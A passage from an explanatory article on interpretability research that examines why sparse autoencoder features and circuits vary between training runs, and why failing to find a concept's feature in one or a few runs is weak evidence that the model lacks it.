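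Features with the same name can also fire differently because of feature absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with "S" that fails to fire on "short". Another run might have the same general feature with different exceptions. Both features would get the same name but would miss different words when used as detectors.

Circuits are less likely to replicate if we require all the same features to recur. Suppose a circuit uses ten features, each with an independent 75% chance of recurring. All ten would recur in only 6% of new runs, or 60% if each had a 95% chance. These figures are rough, since features in a circuit are unlikely to be independent, but they show why matching circuits feature by feature is too strict.

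Comparing the steps makes more sense. The classic example is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C A B", it predicts "C". In a small two-layer model, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, and a later head uses this to find what followed the earlier "B". These heads are parts of the network, so retraining an SAE doesn't change them. With a circuit made of SAE features, two SAE training runs could describe these two steps with different features and still agree about how the model works.

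Agreement on the steps isn't enough if the decomposition leaves out too much. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced every MLP output in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoder reconstructions. The altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half the prompts. Two transcoders could agree on a circuit that works in the altered model but misses something important in the original. Researchers therefore also have to delete or swap the circuit's parts in the original model and check that the model's output changes as predicted.

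### Why one run says so little about absence

One run can show that a direction for some concept exists, because someone can test that direction. If the run contains no such direction, it can't show whether the model lacks the concept or this particular SAE missed it.

Suppose the model does represent the concept, and each run has an independent probability $p$ of giving it a feature. The chance that all of $n$ runs miss it is $(1-p)^n$:

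| Chance of appearing in one run | Missed by 1 run | Missed by all 3 runs | Missed by all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |

If we initially think there is a 50% chance that the model has the feature, and $p$ is 20%, one failed search lowers that chance only to 44%. If $p$ is 5%, it would take 59 runs to bring the chance that they all miss a feature the model has below 5%.

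We also don't know $p$ for a feature nobody has seen. The average over known features would overestimate it, because features that recur often are more likely to have been found. A feature with a 90% chance of appearing in any given run is 18 times as likely to appear as one with a 5% chance.

More seeds only help with misses that depend on the seed. If the training text contains no examples of the concept, every run will probably miss it. The same may happen if the dictionary is too narrow for rare concepts, or if the model represents the concept as a curve or spreads it over several features. In these cases, ten runs can all miss the concept for the same reason, so their agreement doesn't show that the model lacks it.

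A failed search for a concept is more informative if the same search succeeds on similar concepts. For example, a researcher could pick 20 concepts that the model is known to represent and that are about as rare as the missing one. If the SAEs have features for 19 of them, the original concept's absence is worth investigating, but if they have features for only five, it means little. When a concept has labelled examples, training a probe is a simpler way to check whether the activations contain the information. But a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, and researchers can only train probes for concepts they have already thought of.

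That last limit matters most when someone claims that a list of features is complete. In Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, each of the nine runs found about 11,500 features that the other eight lacked. Many of these may be unimportant, but someone would have to examine them to find out, and a tenth run would probably add thousands more.
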